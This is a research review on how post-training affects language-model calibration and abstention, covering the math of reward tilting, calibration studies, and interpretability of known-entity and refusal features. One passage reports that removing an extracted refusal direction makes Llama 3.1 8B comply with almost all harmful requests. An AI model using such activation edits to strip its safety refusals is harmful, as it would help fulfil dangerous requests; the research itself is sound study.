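Next-token training fits a model's probabilities to a corpus, and alignment then optimizes them for a different objective. In OpenAI's GPT-4 charts, calibration error is about ten times higher after alignment than before. Mathematically, RLHF should cause this kind of change even when the reward is accurate and the model's answers stay the same.

### How reward changes the odds

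RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Take a question with two possible answers that earn rewards r₁ and r₂. If the starting model gives the first answer a probability of q, its new probability p should maximize

p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂ − β × [p log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))].

At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

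log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = log(q ÷ (1 − q)) + (r₁ − r₂) ÷ β.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp((r₁ − r₂) ÷ β). With more than two answers, the optimal probabilities are the starting probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescaled to add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting, and DPO aims at the same optimum. Nakkiran and colleagues also use tilting in their theory of why base models are calibrated. In that theory, training tilts the probabilities only if doing so lowers the loss, whereas RLHF tilts them towards reward even if that raises the loss.

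Suppose a calibrated model gives two options probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the first is right on 60% of such questions. If the first option's reward is higher by 0.2 and β is 0.1, alignment multiplies its odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, and the probabilities become 92% and 8%. The first option still has the higher probability and is still right 60% of the time, but the model's confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 32 percentage points. Its cross-entropy loss on these questions rises from 0.67 to 1.05, so pretraining would have pushed the first option's probability back towards 60%.

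This can happen even when the reward is unbiased. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the first option earns 0.6 on average and the second 0.4, the same 0.2 gap as in the example. A model that can't tell which questions are exceptions gets the most reward by choosing the first option every time. Only the KL penalty keeps it from doing so, and halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises its confidence in that option to 99%.

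### When one temperature undoes the change

The damage is easy to reverse in the special case where each answer's reward is a constant c times the logarithm of its starting probability. The new probability is then proportional to the starting probability raised to the power 1 + c ÷ β. This only sharpens the distribution, so dividing the new model's logits by a temperature of 1 + c ÷ β restores the original probabilities on every question. In the example, that temperature is about 5.9.

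Other rewards produce changes that a single temperature can't fully undo. For three calibrated starting points, the table shows the model's confidence in its preferred answer after the tilt, then after a temperature of 5.9. All three rewards have the same effect on the 60% question.

| Starting confidence | Reward proportional to log-probability | Right-or-wrong reward | Fixed bonus of 0.2 for the preferred answer |
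|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92%, then 60% | 92%, then 60% | 92%, then 60% |
| 80% | 99.97%, then 80% | 99.94%, then 78% | 97%, then 64% |
| 90% | over 99.99%, then 90% | over 99.99%, then 85% | 98.5%, then 67% |

A right-or-wrong reward comes close to pure sharpening because a calibrated model already gives more probability to the answers that will earn more reward. A fixed bonus, perhaps for an assertive style, multiplies an answer's odds by the same factor whatever the starting confidence, so a temperature that corrects the 60% question leaves the model underconfident on the other questions. If the bonus goes to the less likely option, that option rises from 40% to 83% and the other falls from 60% to 17%. No temperature can correct this, because temperature never changes the order of the options.

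An early experiment suggested that RLHF mostly sharpens a model's probabilities. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested RLHF models trained to be helpful and harmless, starting from base models they had found to be well calibrated. The RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. A single temperature would probably not have worked for all three if the rewards had distorted the probabilities differently for each kind of question. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

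A single temperature worked less well for later models. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it left calibration errors of 6% to 11% in four aligned models. On ARC-Challenge, which they did not use to fit the temperature, it reduced Vicuna-7B's error from 8.5% to 2.2% but OLMo 2 7B's only from 13.3% to 11.6%. Some of the remaining error may have existed before alignment. The researchers chose these four models because they were poorly calibrated, and passed over Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. Their results therefore show that aligned models can have errors a single temperature won't fix, but can't establish how common such errors are.

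### Preference collapse

In the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues blame for overconfidence, a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do:

p(preferred) ÷ (p(preferred) + p(rejected)) > share of people who prefer it.

The tilt formula shows how this can happen without any error in training. A standard reward model is trained so that 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−reward gap)) matches the share of judges who prefer the first of two responses. If 60% prefer it, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose the starting model gives both responses equal probability. RLHF with β = 1 then gives the first response 60%, matching the judges, but with β = 0.1 it gives 98%. That may suit developers who want the response most people prefer, but the probability no longer reflects how divided the judges were.

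Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse, in which a model learns to put nearly all its probability on one response, also leads it to put nearly all its probability on one answer to a factual multiple-choice question, whether or not that answer is right. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate preference collapse as the cause. They only demonstrate the overconfidence and a way to correct it.

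### Fine-tuning or preference optimization

Researchers disagree about which stage of alignment does the most harm. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* attributed the most harm to instruction tuning. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs, or passes through the data, on one of two datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 instruction-response pairs that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, and OpenAssistant has 11,000 pairs written by volunteers. The researchers cut the datasets to the same size for a fair comparison. They measured calibration with the same three tests they had used for pretraining, including MMLU.

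Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm, and on MMLU the model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one epoch, but calibration worsened over the next two. The researchers suspect that OpenAssistant's greater variety helped. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, also limited the damage, with ECE often rising by only about 0.001 as training continued. Three epochs of RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses, didn't make calibration significantly worse.

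Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite pattern in three public versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. They measured semantic confidence, which is the share of a model's sampled answers that agree in meaning. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated on this measure, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Their theory had predicted this because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

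The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 study is a weak test of whether RLHF is harmless, because its RLHF run used LoRA, which the same researchers had found to protect calibration, and started from the model that fine-tuning had already harmed most. The SFT results also fit the theory better than they first appear to. A proper scoring rule rewards calibration only on the training data, and a model that sees the same small set of responses three times can learn to be nearly certain of each one, which is unjustified on new questions. This would explain why calibration sometimes improved in the first epoch and then deteriorated. The studies also use different measures, and a model's probabilities for particular tokens can change without affecting how often its answers agree in meaning.

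*Know When You're Wrong* makes a closer comparison by training Qwen3-4B with different objectives on identical data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For DPO, the preferred responses were the SFT targets, and the rejected ones were random wrong options for classification questions and empty responses for mathematics and trivia. Training a model to prefer right answers to empty responses does little to lower its confidence in plausible wrong answers, so part of DPO's poor result may come from this choice of pairs. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares objectives but doesn't show how a base model's first alignment affects calibration.

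*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares released models from successive stages of training. In one sequence, Llama-3.1-8B went through SFT on 940,000 examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its confidence began to inflate during SFT. In this sequence and a Mistral one, DPO and reinforcement learning increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. Pure sharpening could also produce a large increase, by raising the model's confidence in errors it was already making, so the count can't show whether adjusting the temperature would correct the model's confidence.

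These studies suggest that preference optimization and reinforcement learning cause overconfidence more consistently than SFT, whose harm depends on the data and the length of training. SFT can still make some confidence measures less reliable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked six measures with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 1 if discarding the least confident outputs removes the worst ones first and 0 if it does no better than chance. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, SFT raised the PRR of average token probability from 0.06 to about 0.35. It lowered the PRR of another measure from 0.09 to −0.24, which means that outputs with higher confidence scores tended to be worse.

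Alignment often makes a model's probabilities less calibrated, but it can evidently still teach the model to decline more questions and make better-supported claims. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found that the model refused more often after DPO than after SFT, while also making more claims that the evidence supported. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of its claims that were supported.

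### Reward models that favour confident wording

The tilt favors whatever the reward model rates highly, including statements of confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor confidence by attaching a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score from 0 to 3 to another. The models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when human judges or the dataset's other labels had marked the response as the worse of a pair. The models also became much worse at picking the better response in a pair when it had a low confidence score and the worse response had a high one.

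Before RLHF, the language models gave a range of confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Afterwards, they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. Leng and colleagues' results on calibration are mixed, although they conclude that ordinary PPO makes it worse. For Llama3-8B, PPO reduced the ECE of stated confidence in nine of twelve comparisons, but much of that improvement came from higher accuracy. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Both ECE values are close to the model's error rate, which is consistent with a model that was almost completely certain both before and after PPO and became right more often.

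A better test of their explanation is to change the reward model's inputs. The table shows results for Llama3-8B answering without reasoning. In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could influence the scores directly. The fourth row uses the same prompts but a corrected reward model that the researchers trained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

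| Training | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.093 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068 | 0.651 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.096 | 0.505 | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Same, with corrected reward model | 0.027 | 0.612 | 0.121 | 0.557 |

When the uncorrected reward model scored statements of confidence, those statements became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Correcting the reward model restored most of their usefulness and improved calibration, which is good evidence that the reward model's bias can make a model overstate its confidence. The corrected version was hardly better than the SFT model at ranking answers, though, so the main benefit was better calibration.

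### The effect of the chat format

Aligned models normally use a chat format that marks text as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this format from the effect of training. They tested six base models and their aligned versions on MMLU, running each aligned model once with the chat format and once with the base model's plain prompt. The table shows ECE, calculated from the probabilities of all four options.

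| Model | Base | Aligned, plain prompt | Aligned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, alignment training added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error and raised accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points to the error and raised accuracy by 1.1. Most of the miscalibration is therefore in the weights, and developers can't remove it by changing the prompt. Before alignment, the smaller Qwen and Gemma models were better calibrated than the larger ones, or nearly as well calibrated, but they had much larger errors afterwards. This suggests that a well-calibrated base model won't necessarily stay well calibrated after alignment.

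The format had a larger effect when the researchers asked the models to judge an answer. The researchers presented each option either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models' confidence was higher for the assistant's version by 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 points when the models gave a percentage, and 27 points when they gave a phrase such as "somewhat high". The models were less confident in the user's version even though models often agree too readily with users.

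These judgments were also inconsistent. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% for answers shown as the assistant's, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% for answers shown as the user's. GPT-5.2 had a smaller version of the same bias, with a gap of 8 to 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer it appears to have written as one it had reason to give. The researchers assigned every option to the assistant in turn rather than letting the model choose, so the label alone was enough to raise the model's confidence. Showing a model its answer as though a user had written it reduced the ECE of its judgments by 10 to 26 points on average. Developers can do this without training the model, but it doesn't help a user who only reads the original answer.

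### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Most of this evidence concerns short answers. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems:

- The SFT version learned from a larger model's solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer.
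- The reinforcement learning version earned a reward when its own final answer was right.
- The distillation version wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token, a method called on-policy distillation.

The researchers measured confidence by how strongly a model's next-token probabilities favoured one continuation. In the first test, they checked whether confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. In the second, they used confidence during reasoning to stop unpromising attempts early. In the third, they ranked the completed attempts by confidence and took a majority vote among the top 10% instead of among all of them. The figures for the first and third tests are averages over four benchmarks. The column for AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, compares the full token budget with 30% of it.

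| Training | Before: AUROC | During: AIME 2024 accuracy | After: accuracy, all attempts vs top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | not reported | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

No method gave the most useful confidence at every stage of an attempt. The reinforcement learning model's early confidence was worse than chance, but its confidence in completed attempts was the only one that clearly improved the vote. A reward for the final answer doesn't directly train the model's confidence at the start. Once the model had committed to an approach, its confidence in right and wrong attempts quickly diverged.

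The AUROC of 0.320 means that this model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail than on problems it would solve. Reversing its confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than the distillation model's 0.644. But a developer would have to know that training had reversed them, and on AIME 2024 the AUROC was 0.464, close to chance.

With distillation, by contrast, the model's confidence was informative early in the reasoning, but later its wrong attempts became more confident than its right ones. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a related problem in the confidence that distilled models state in words. The student copies the teacher's high confidence and reports nearly 100%, though it fails more often than the teacher. The paper proposes replacing the teacher's confidence with the share of the student's own attempts that are correct.

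Li and colleagues improved the results by using only the part of each attempt where confidence was reliable. For the reinforcement learning model, they used the last 40% of the reasoning, which raised accuracy to 63.5% with the top 5% of attempts, 6.1 points above an ordinary vote. For distillation, they used the first 60%, which helped but left the confidence-based vote below the ordinary one. They chose these ranges from AIME 2024, which was also one of the four tests.

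The experiment is presented as a study of calibration, but all three tests measure ranking, so they don't show whether any version's probabilities match its accuracy. The tests also cover only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model. Because the starting model was already aligned, the experiment shows how further training redistributes confidence, not what remains of a base model's confidence after alignment.

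### What this means for uncertainty trained earlier

The effect of alignment on earlier training depends on how a model represents its uncertainty. An abstention response such as [IDK] is the most affected, because its probability falls whenever the total probability of answering rises. Even a modest difference in reward can overturn the odds set by pretraining. Suppose a pretrained model gives [IDK] 50% on a hard question, its best answer 30%, and all other answers 20% together. If the reward for any answer is 0.2 higher than for abstaining, and β is 0.1, the tilt cuts [IDK] to 12% and raises the best answer to 53%. A model that always picks its most likely response will then guess instead of abstaining. If the reward favours abstaining by the same amount, [IDK] rises to 88%.

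Alignment can make confidence stated in words less reliable for a similar reason if the reward model scores text that includes it. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, stated confidence largely kept its ability to rank answers after ordinary PPO, but lost almost all of it when the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. A developer who teaches a model to state percentages before alignment would therefore need a reward model that doesn't favor high percentages, or would need to keep those statements out of the text it scores.

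Relative probabilities are more likely to survive alignment. The tilt doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers that earn the same reward, so if judges can't tell which of two birthdays is right, the model's preference between them should in theory survive. Where alignment mainly sharpens the probabilities, the ranking of questions by confidence should also survive, and developers can correct the numbers afterwards. But the signal reversed in the reinforcement learning model, so assuming this without a test is risky, especially for models that reason at length.

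The formula describes only the probabilities of a model's outputs, so it places no direct limits on the model's internal states. A classifier that reads those states could keep working after alignment even if the model stops saying "I don't know", but training can also change the states. Developers who want to preserve an early uncertainty signal should therefore measure its ranking ability and calibration separately after each training stage, because refitting its scores can repair only the calibration.

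## Whether abstention training creates self-knowledge or uses signals already present

A model's internal states may contain information about what it doesn't know, even when it answers confidently. If base models already have this information, abstention training only has to connect it to the words "I don't know", which developers can do after pretraining. If base models lack it, later training would have to create it, and the case would be stronger for starting abstention training during pretraining, while the model is still learning facts.

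A base model's sampled answers can vary by the right amount, making it well calibrated, even if the model has no internal signal that marks a question as unknown and could trigger an abstention. Researchers therefore look for such a signal directly.

### How researchers find and test internal features

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. Researchers treat the list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to some property, such as whether a name is familiar to the model. The simplest method is to average the lists for familiar names, average those for unfamiliar names, and subtract one average from the other to get the direction.

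A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current state. Most strengths are zero for any given token, so researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

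To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the internal state as the model runs. To remove a feature, they subtract the part of the state that lies along its direction. For example, if the state were (3, 4) and the feature's direction were (1, 0), steering by 5 would give (8, 4) and removing the feature would give (0, 4).

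### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders trained on the base model for features that separated the two groups. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". Both separated known from unknown entities of all four kinds.

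These features also affected the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers steered it with the unknown-entity feature, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from only some before steering. This steering could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Steering with the known-entity feature had the opposite effect and led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. To remove the unknown-entity direction, the researchers changed the weights so that no layer could write along it, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

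Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning used a mechanism already formed during pretraining. But the changes they made to the model's internal state to steer it were about twice the size of the state itself, and changes that large may affect the model in ways that the feature normally doesn't.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the same features. Strong steering raised abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. Setting the unknown-entity feature near the top of its natural range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in abstention, and the reverse swap removed 7%, but neither effect was clearly different from zero.

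The single feature therefore looks less like the model's usual mechanism for abstaining. Che and Li got better results when they repeated the swaps with a broader signal, the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it in reproduced 89% of the normal difference in abstention, but taking it out removed only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Llama may hold the same information in several places, so removing it from one has little effect. These swaps changed only one token at one layer, while Ferrando and colleagues blocked their direction throughout the model, so the two removal results don't contradict each other.

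### Knowing a name and knowing the answer

A model may recognize a person without being able to recall that person's birthday. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that for about half of 3,669 entities, Gemma 2 2B recalled some of the tested facts but not others. They trained classifiers on a model's internal state just before the answer to predict whether it would recall a particular fact. The AUROC was about 0.90 for Gemma 2 models and about 0.85 for Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters. For the 70-million-parameter Pythia it was 0.55, barely better than chance. In models large enough to have the signal, it appeared very early in pretraining.

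This test was easier than predicting ordinary mistakes. Tamoyan and colleagues labelled a fact "known" if most of the right answer's tokens ranked among the model's top 500 predictions, and "forgotten" if most ranked in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. These labels leave out many close cases, and the model could still get a "known" fact wrong.

A model can also fail to act on a clear internal signal. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about real places and people and about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A classifier could perfectly separate the model's activations for the two groups from the fifth layer on, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented places and people. Steering the model along the average difference between the two groups' activations made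 it refuse less often.

Directions based on the opening words of a response worked better. Combining a direction that favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with a smaller amount of one that favours refusals raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 questions about plausible but invented subjects, such as the Treaty of Valmora. It caused one false refusal on 55 questions about real subjects.

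In the base model, real entities were further towards the cautious openings than invented ones. After instruction tuning, invented entities were further towards them, as they should be. One would expect this if later training links an existing signal to a suitable response, but there were few questions, and many of the invented names were obviously made up.

### Which response is the default

Training could teach a model to answer by default and decline when it detects that it lacks knowledge, or to decline by default and answer when it detects that it has relevant knowledge.

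Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses signals already present in the model. A "can't answer" pathway is on by default and makes Claude respond that it has too little information. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this pathway and Claude answers. They don't suppress it for the unknown name Michael Batkin, so Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess.

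This can also explain some ordinary false answers. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the familiar name may still suppress the pathway, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer.

The model's default of declining to answer seems to come from fine-tuning. Features that respond to the chat format activate the "can't answer" pathway. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the same model guessed pickleball. The evidence comes from a small number of short prompts, and the researchers had to push features well beyond their usual strength to change the answers. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

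Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. Of 784 questions, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. On the 296 older questions, it gave 156 wrong answers and never declined. The model had apparently learned to abstain when a question looked recent, which is a poor guide to whether it knows the answer. But among the recent questions, the model's internal state predicted refusals almost ten percentage points better than the wording did, so the date wasn't the only influence.

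A sparse autoencoder for this model contained several features associated with refusals. One of them promoted the word "As", the usual start of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers, and concludes that the model attempts an answer by default and abstains as an exception. Failing to find a feature in one imperfect autoencoder is weak evidence for this conclusion, but the lack of refusals on older questions also supports it.

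Steering the model's internal state mostly changed how responses began. When the model was steered towards refusal on questions it had got wrong, 97% of its responses opened with refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Making the model start with those words, without steering, worked about as well. Steering away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so the model had mostly refused questions it could not answer correctly. The same steering left 93% of correct answers correct.

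Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or declines by default. Among recent questions that the models failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% and Qwen about 37%, with Gemma 2 2B in between. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. Kazei found no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma, although Ferrando and colleagues note that Gemma 2's developers used some data that encouraged refusals.

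The suggestion fits the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which new labels on unfamiliar questions changed a model's default response. But Llama, Qwen and Gemma also differ in their pretraining, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of post-training.

Post-training may also strengthen the signal itself. On PopQA, a classifier that read Llama's internal state was 25 percentage points better at predicting whether Llama's answer would be right than one that read only the question. The advantage was 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the gap. Training Llama on its own confident errors may have made the signal clearer, or the signal may already have been clearer after pretraining. Testing the base versions would help distinguish these explanations, but Kazei tested only post-trained models.

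### What carries over from the base model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

One study located factual knowledge by copying internal states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checking where this changed the model's verdict. The locations were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in Llama. States copied from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but states copied in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones.

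The direction that separates true statements from false ones also carried over. On six datasets, a classifier trained on the Llama base model's states was within four percentage points of one trained on the final model's states. This suggests that uncertainty signals may carry over too, but judging a supplied statement is a different task from predicting whether one can answer a question.

Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, not abstention from lack of knowledge. They extracted a refusal direction from each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and applied each direction to the final version. The table shows how often the final version then refused.

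| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Model after SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Final model | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the final model. It worked partly in the SFT version, where adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

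Finally, Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons cause the change in confidence after post-training. These neurons make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing which token is most likely. Mostly the same neurons did this before and after post-training, so they don't explain the change.

The refusal result may bear on abstention. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions from Qwen3-4B for harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions about fictional things. Steering with any one of them also affected the other kinds of abstention, which suggests that the directions share a component. If post-training creates that component, much of the abstention response may come from post-training, even where the knowledge signal comes from pretraining. Itai and colleagues tested only post-trained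 models, so they can't show when the shared component developed.

### Implications for timing

On this evidence, pretraining gives a model much of the information it needs to abstain on unfamiliar names, and later training largely determines whether it uses that information. This supports teaching abstention after pretraining, and may be why a few thousand fine-tuning examples can change a model's behaviour so much. But those examples can also teach the model to rely on the wrong cue, as the dates in Qwen3's refusals suggest. Before fine-tuning, developers could check whether a classifier can predict the base model's errors on a subject. If it can't, fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels for that subject may well teach the model to respond to superficial features of the questions.

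Early training can help more where the base model's signal is weak, as it may be for obscure facts about familiar people. The [IDK] objective responds to errors on individual tokens, so it might produce a finer signal than familiarity with a name, though none of these studies tested that. To test it directly, researchers could continue pretraining two copies of a base model on the same text, one with the [IDK] objective and one with the ordinary loss, and then give both the same abstention fine-tuning. If classifiers predicted errors better in the [IDK] copy, on questions that both copies answered equally well, the early training would have added self-knowledge.

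Most of the evidence comes from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the only commercial model tested is Claude 3.5 Haiku. Steering was less effective in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2-billion-parameter version, so the results may not extend to much larger models. Nearly all the experiments on ignorance use short factual questions, mostly about a named person, place or work. A model partway through a long calculation or programming task may not encounter an unfamiliar name, so it would need some other signal that it is about to make a mistake.

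## Whether early training survives and whether later training needs it

Later training could erase a model's earlier habit of abstaining. It might also teach abstention to a model that never learned it, which would make the early training unnecessary. Most experiments on either possibility use questions that nobody could answer, such as a math problem with a missing number, because these are easy to make and grade. Abstaining on them requires a model to detect missing information in the question, which is a different task from detecting gaps in its own knowledge.

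### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how ordinary reinforcement learning affects refusals. They trained four open models with a right-or-wrong reward on about 40,000 competition math problems, all answerable.

After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable math word problems, fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax. The reward explains this loss well, because it favours guessing on any problem the model might solve, and refusing earned no reward on any training problem.

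The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only refusals on them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by altering the originals, for instance by deleting a key condition. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% of the problems were unanswerable. The table shows the results after ordinary training and after training with the 10% mixture. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, and GSM8K contains ordinary school math problems.

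| Model | UMWP refused | SelfAware refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The mixture worked for three of the four models, with a modest loss of accuracy. The SelfAware result is harder to interpret because the test included no answerable factual questions, so it couldn't detect blanket refusal.

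Before reinforcement learning, these models refused only 0% to 20% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the researchers had not taught them to abstain. The experiment therefore shows that a right-or-wrong reward removes a weak tendency to refuse, but not how long a strong tendency deliberately taught in pretraining would last.

### Models trained to reason

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss in models trained to reason at length. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets, including some with false premises and some about events after a model's training. The researchers measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counted as abstention, including a request for the missing detail.

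AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in math and science, where the training had improved accuracy.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this headline figure averages only two pairs of models. Both reasoning models also learned by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating it by testing checkpoints from each stage of Tülu 3's post-training. SFT and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced it. But abstention on questions that lacked necessary context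 had already dropped sharply during SFT. The researchers suspect that the SFT data contained few such questions. Any stage can apparently reduce abstention on a kind of question if its training data gives the model no reason to abstain on such questions.

More reasoning didn't restore the lost abstention. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but abstention did not improve on one set of math problems and fell on another. Its reasoning often included expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer.

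Newer open models show the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The instruction-tuned versions were, overall, better at abstaining than at solving. Reasoning training also tends to raise accuracy on answerable questions, which widens the gap between solving and abstaining, so this comparison overstates the loss of abstention.

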